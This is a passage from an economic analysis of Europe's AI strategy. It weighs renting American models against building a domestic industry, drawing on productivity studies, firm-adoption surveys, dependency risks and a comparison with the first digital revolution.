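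Shallow use matters because the largest gains from new technologies have usually come after firms reorganised their work. Lane cites the economist Paul David, who found that electricity took decades to raise productivity noticeably because factories first had to change their layouts and production methods. A firm whose staff use a chatbot now and then has barely begun to reorganise its work.

### What AI has done for European firms

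AI raised labour productivity at EU firms by 4% on average, according to *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. The paper found no job losses in the short run, and workers at firms that adopted AI earned higher wages.

The researchers matched each EU firm with similar American firms and used the Americans' adoption rate to predict its own. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because well-managed firms may be both more productive and quicker to try AI. Suppose 40% of American food manufacturers with about 200 workers use AI, but only 15% of American furniture makers of that size do. A Spanish food manufacturer of that size then counts as more exposed to AI than a similar-sized Spanish furniture maker, however well either is managed.

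This removes the effect of good Spanish management, but not the effect of changes across an industry on both sides of the Atlantic. If food manufacturers everywhere also bought better packaging machines in those years, part of the 4% could come from the machines.

The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment, software or other capital. This weakens the claim that users need little investment. If capital earns a third of income, a firm needs about 12% more capital per worker to raise labour productivity by 4% through capital alone:

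1/3 × 12% = 4%

A firm with €100,000 of capital per worker would have to add about €12,000 per worker. That is far less than it costs to build AI, but a firm with 200 workers would still need €2.4 million. The ECB finds that firms have mostly paid for AI from their own funds so far, which favours profitable firms. Euro area firms expected AI to make up about 9% of their total investment in 2026.

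Medium-sized and large firms gained most in the study by Aldasoro and colleagues, which puts Europe at a disadvantage because its firms are smaller on average than American ones. Firms that also invested in software, data or training gained more. If output per worker rose by 4% at firms employing a third of all workers, it would rise by about 1.3% across the whole economy.

Revoltella and colleagues, who also worked on that study, estimate that big data and AI added 0.34 percentage points to the EU's total factor productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, or about 12% of it. This implies total growth of about 2.8%, which is plausible for the whole period but not for a single year, so the yearly contribution was probably less than 0.1 points. Most of the period came before firms had AI agents, so the estimate is a poor guide to what current systems can add.

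*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also finds a positive link between AI use and labour productivity in European countries. The link was strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. The study controls for fixed differences between countries, such as one having long been richer than another, but it does not establish that AI raised productivity. Colajanni wrote it for Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce, which help companies adopt AI and have an interest in promoting it. Small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country.

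These results give some support to the argument for renting, because EU firms have raised their productivity although the EU lacks a large AI industry. They also suggest that the benefits have been modest so far and have gone mainly to firms that could afford to invest.

### Competitors at home and abroad

Firms may also adopt AI because they fear falling behind competitors. Baumann and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries at the end of 2025. They first asked each firm how many similar firms had invested in AI, in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most guessed too low. On average, firms underestimated the share by 14 percentage points at home and by seven in the three large countries.

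The researchers then gave half of the firms the correct figures. Those firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the rest. The researchers calculated from the changes in firms' beliefs that when a firm raised its estimate of how many rivals at home would invest in AI by one percentage point, its own planned AI share rose by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

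A firm might respond more to domestic competitors because it shares customers with them. It might also learn more from them, since they have similar workers, laws and suppliers. The effect was stronger in domestic markets with more competition, which fits the first explanation. The experiment measured plans rather than spending, and some firms may drop their plans when they see the price.

These findings partly support the case for renting, because they suggest that some firms lag only because they don't know what their competitors are doing. Telling them costs almost nothing compared with building data centres. But the findings also suggest that AI use will not spread evenly across Europe on its own. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. If Romanian firms mainly watch each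 other, Danish adoption will do little to speed up theirs. The same may be true of American adoption, though the experiment included no questions about American competitors.

### Whether it helps to have AI companies nearby

People who want Europe to build its own AI often argue that local developers speed up adoption because their engineers can visit customers and their former employees take jobs in other industries. This is plausible and could be one reason American firms use AI for more purposes than European firms do.

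Differences within the EU give little support to the idea that a local AI industry increases AI use. France has Mistral, and Germany has SAP and Helsing, yet only 25% of firms in France, Germany and Italy had invested in AI by June 2025, compared with 29% in the other nine countries that Baumann and colleagues studied. Austria, which has no AI developer on Mistral's scale, had the highest share, at 48%. Denmark, Finland and Sweden lead in Eurostat's figures. Their advantage may come from digital skills or good management. A local AI industry might still help countries that lack these, but high use does not require one.

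Firms that make little or no use of AI often told the ECB that they lacked the skills. If AI specialists follow relocating start-ups to the United States, European firms will find it harder to hire them. Their departure would probably hurt firms that develop AI more than firms that use it. An insurer that wants to process claims faster, for example, needs people who understand insurance and software, not people who can train a leading model. Some specialists have both kinds of skills, though, and they are the most likely to receive American offers.

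Europe has many researchers but struggles to turn their work into products and to spread new technology through the economy. Lagarde points out that the EU has about 6% of the world's population but 15% of its researchers, and that it produces almost a fifth of the most-cited scientific publications.

### Higher prices and loss of access

A supplier can raise its price once customers would find it expensive to leave. Suppose the German machine maker has built its design work around one American model, and switching to another with the same €100,000 annual fee would cost €150,000. If the machine maker plans three years ahead, its supplier can raise the fee to almost €150,000 a year before switching becomes worthwhile. The machine maker's yearly gain would then fall from €300,000 to about €250,000.

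Competition limits such price increases. Several American companies sell similar models, and firms can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Mistral offers such models. If only one supplier had a model good enough for a particular job, it could charge far more. Price increases are therefore a greater risk for firms that need the best models than for those with routine tasks. Open-weight models do little to reduce dependence on American cloud companies unless firms run them elsewhere.

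Losing access to foreign AI altogether would do more damage. Revoltella and colleagues warn that European technology companies could be exposed to sudden changes in American corporate strategy, regulation or foreign policy that they cannot control. The EIB expects generative AI to make Europe more dependent on foreign technology.

For a single firm, the risk may be worth taking. If the machine maker lost access for six months, it would lose €150,000 in benefits and perhaps another €500,000 because its staff could no longer easily work the old way. With a 2% chance of this happening in any year, the expected cost is:

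2% × €650,000 = €13,000 a year

That is small beside a yearly gain of €300,000, so it makes sense for the firm to keep renting. But a government would underestimate the risk to the country if it just added up these sums, because a political dispute could cut off thousands of firms, hospitals and public offices at once, and they would all want the same replacements. Each firm also ignores that its dependence gives a foreign government more power over its country.

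This is a good reason for Europe to have some AI capacity of its own, but not necessarily to match American spending. Enough computing to keep hospitals, banks and power networks running on older or open-weight models would cost much less than competing to build the best ones. This capacity would not protect ordinary firms from higher prices, and it would have to grow as more essential services came to depend on AI.

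### The first digital revolution

Europe has relied on foreign technology before, and access to it was not enough for Europe to keep up with the United States. In the 1990s and 2000s, European firms could buy the same computers, software and internet services as American ones, but Europe's labour productivity still fell from 95% of the American level in 1995 to less than 80%.

Much of this loss came from not having the digital industries. Outside the main information and communication industries, American productivity grew only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than Europe's between 2000 and 2019, according to the Draghi report's figures. Over 19 years, that adds up to a gap of about 4%, while the fall from 95% to 80% is a relative loss of about 16%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and countries, but it suggests that building technology mattered more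 than the argument for renting implies.

However, productivity figures can exaggerate what Europeans lost. Suppose an American company doubles the speed of its chips without raising the price. Statisticians record much higher productivity in American chip making, but a French bank also gets a chip twice as fast for the same money. Europeans can therefore enjoy many of the benefits even as Europe falls behind in measured output, though the profits and well-paid jobs remain in the United States.

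American finance and professional services firms also used AI more than their European counterparts, even though both had the same access to it. Lagarde adds that others captured a disproportionate share of the commercial gains.

AI differs from earlier computing in ways that could help Europe. A firm can subscribe to a model in minutes, whereas it once had to install its own servers, and about as many EU firms as American ones have started using generative AI. But computers were also easier to buy than to use well, and the EIB's figures show that American firms already apply AI more broadly. The history of computing therefore gives Europe more reason to worry about reorganising slowly than about renting technology.

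The disadvantage of adopting AI late may also grow over time. In *Adopting and investing in AI*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) found from the ECB's survey that firms already using AI plan to put a larger share of their investment into it than firms that do not use it. If that continues, the gap between early users and other firms will widen, both within Europe and between Europe and the United States.

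### Specialising in applications

Europe could build products on top of the leading models, a middle course between building those models and merely renting them. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, favours this approach in DW's *AI* (2026), arguing that Europe should apply AI to fields in which it is already strong, such as health, where "we have fantastic health data in Europe, much better than in the US". Thomas Saueressig of SAP wants to use AI in manufacturing, though SAP would also profit from selling the software.

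Europe keeps more of the money spent on AI when European companies build applications on foreign models. If a European hospital pays €100 for American software that examines X-rays, the whole €100 leaves Europe. If it buys the software from a Dutch company that pays €20 to use an American model, €80 stays in Europe, and the Dutch company can also sell the software abroad.

Some evidence suggests that Europe has an advantage here. Revoltella and colleagues find larger productivity gains from big data and AI in high-tech manufacturing, where the EU has many firms. They also report that EU start-ups already tend to concentrate on applied and industrial AI. Factories can use image recognition to detect faulty parts, so the strong link Colajanni found for that technology fits this too.

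Health data are a less certain advantage. Good records help only if a company can use them, and a start-up that must negotiate separately with hospitals in each country may get less data than an American competitor gets from one large hospital group. Aghion also expects Europe's rules to attract customers who want safer and more ethical AI. That could happen in medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, but surveys of what people want from AI are not evidence of what they will pay for.

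A company that builds on someone else's model also risks having its supplier become a competitor. If the American developer starts selling its own X-ray software, it pays no fee to use the model and knows how much customers use it. The Dutch company would then need something the developer cannot easily copy, such as exclusive data, regulatory approval or close ties with hospitals.

Specialising in existing strengths could also keep Europe in the middle technology trap. A car maker that uses AI to improve its engines becomes more productive but remains in a mature industry. Using AI to discover new drugs or run a new kind of robot would do more to change what Europe produces, but is riskier.

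Aghion sees a need for better financing even if Europe concentrates on applications. In the same interview, he calls for longer-term research funding, more venture capital, more pension funds and a Franco-German agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency that helped to create the internet. A company developing software for hospitals does not need a $40 billion funding round, but it may well need the €50 million or €100 million that European companies find hardest to raise.
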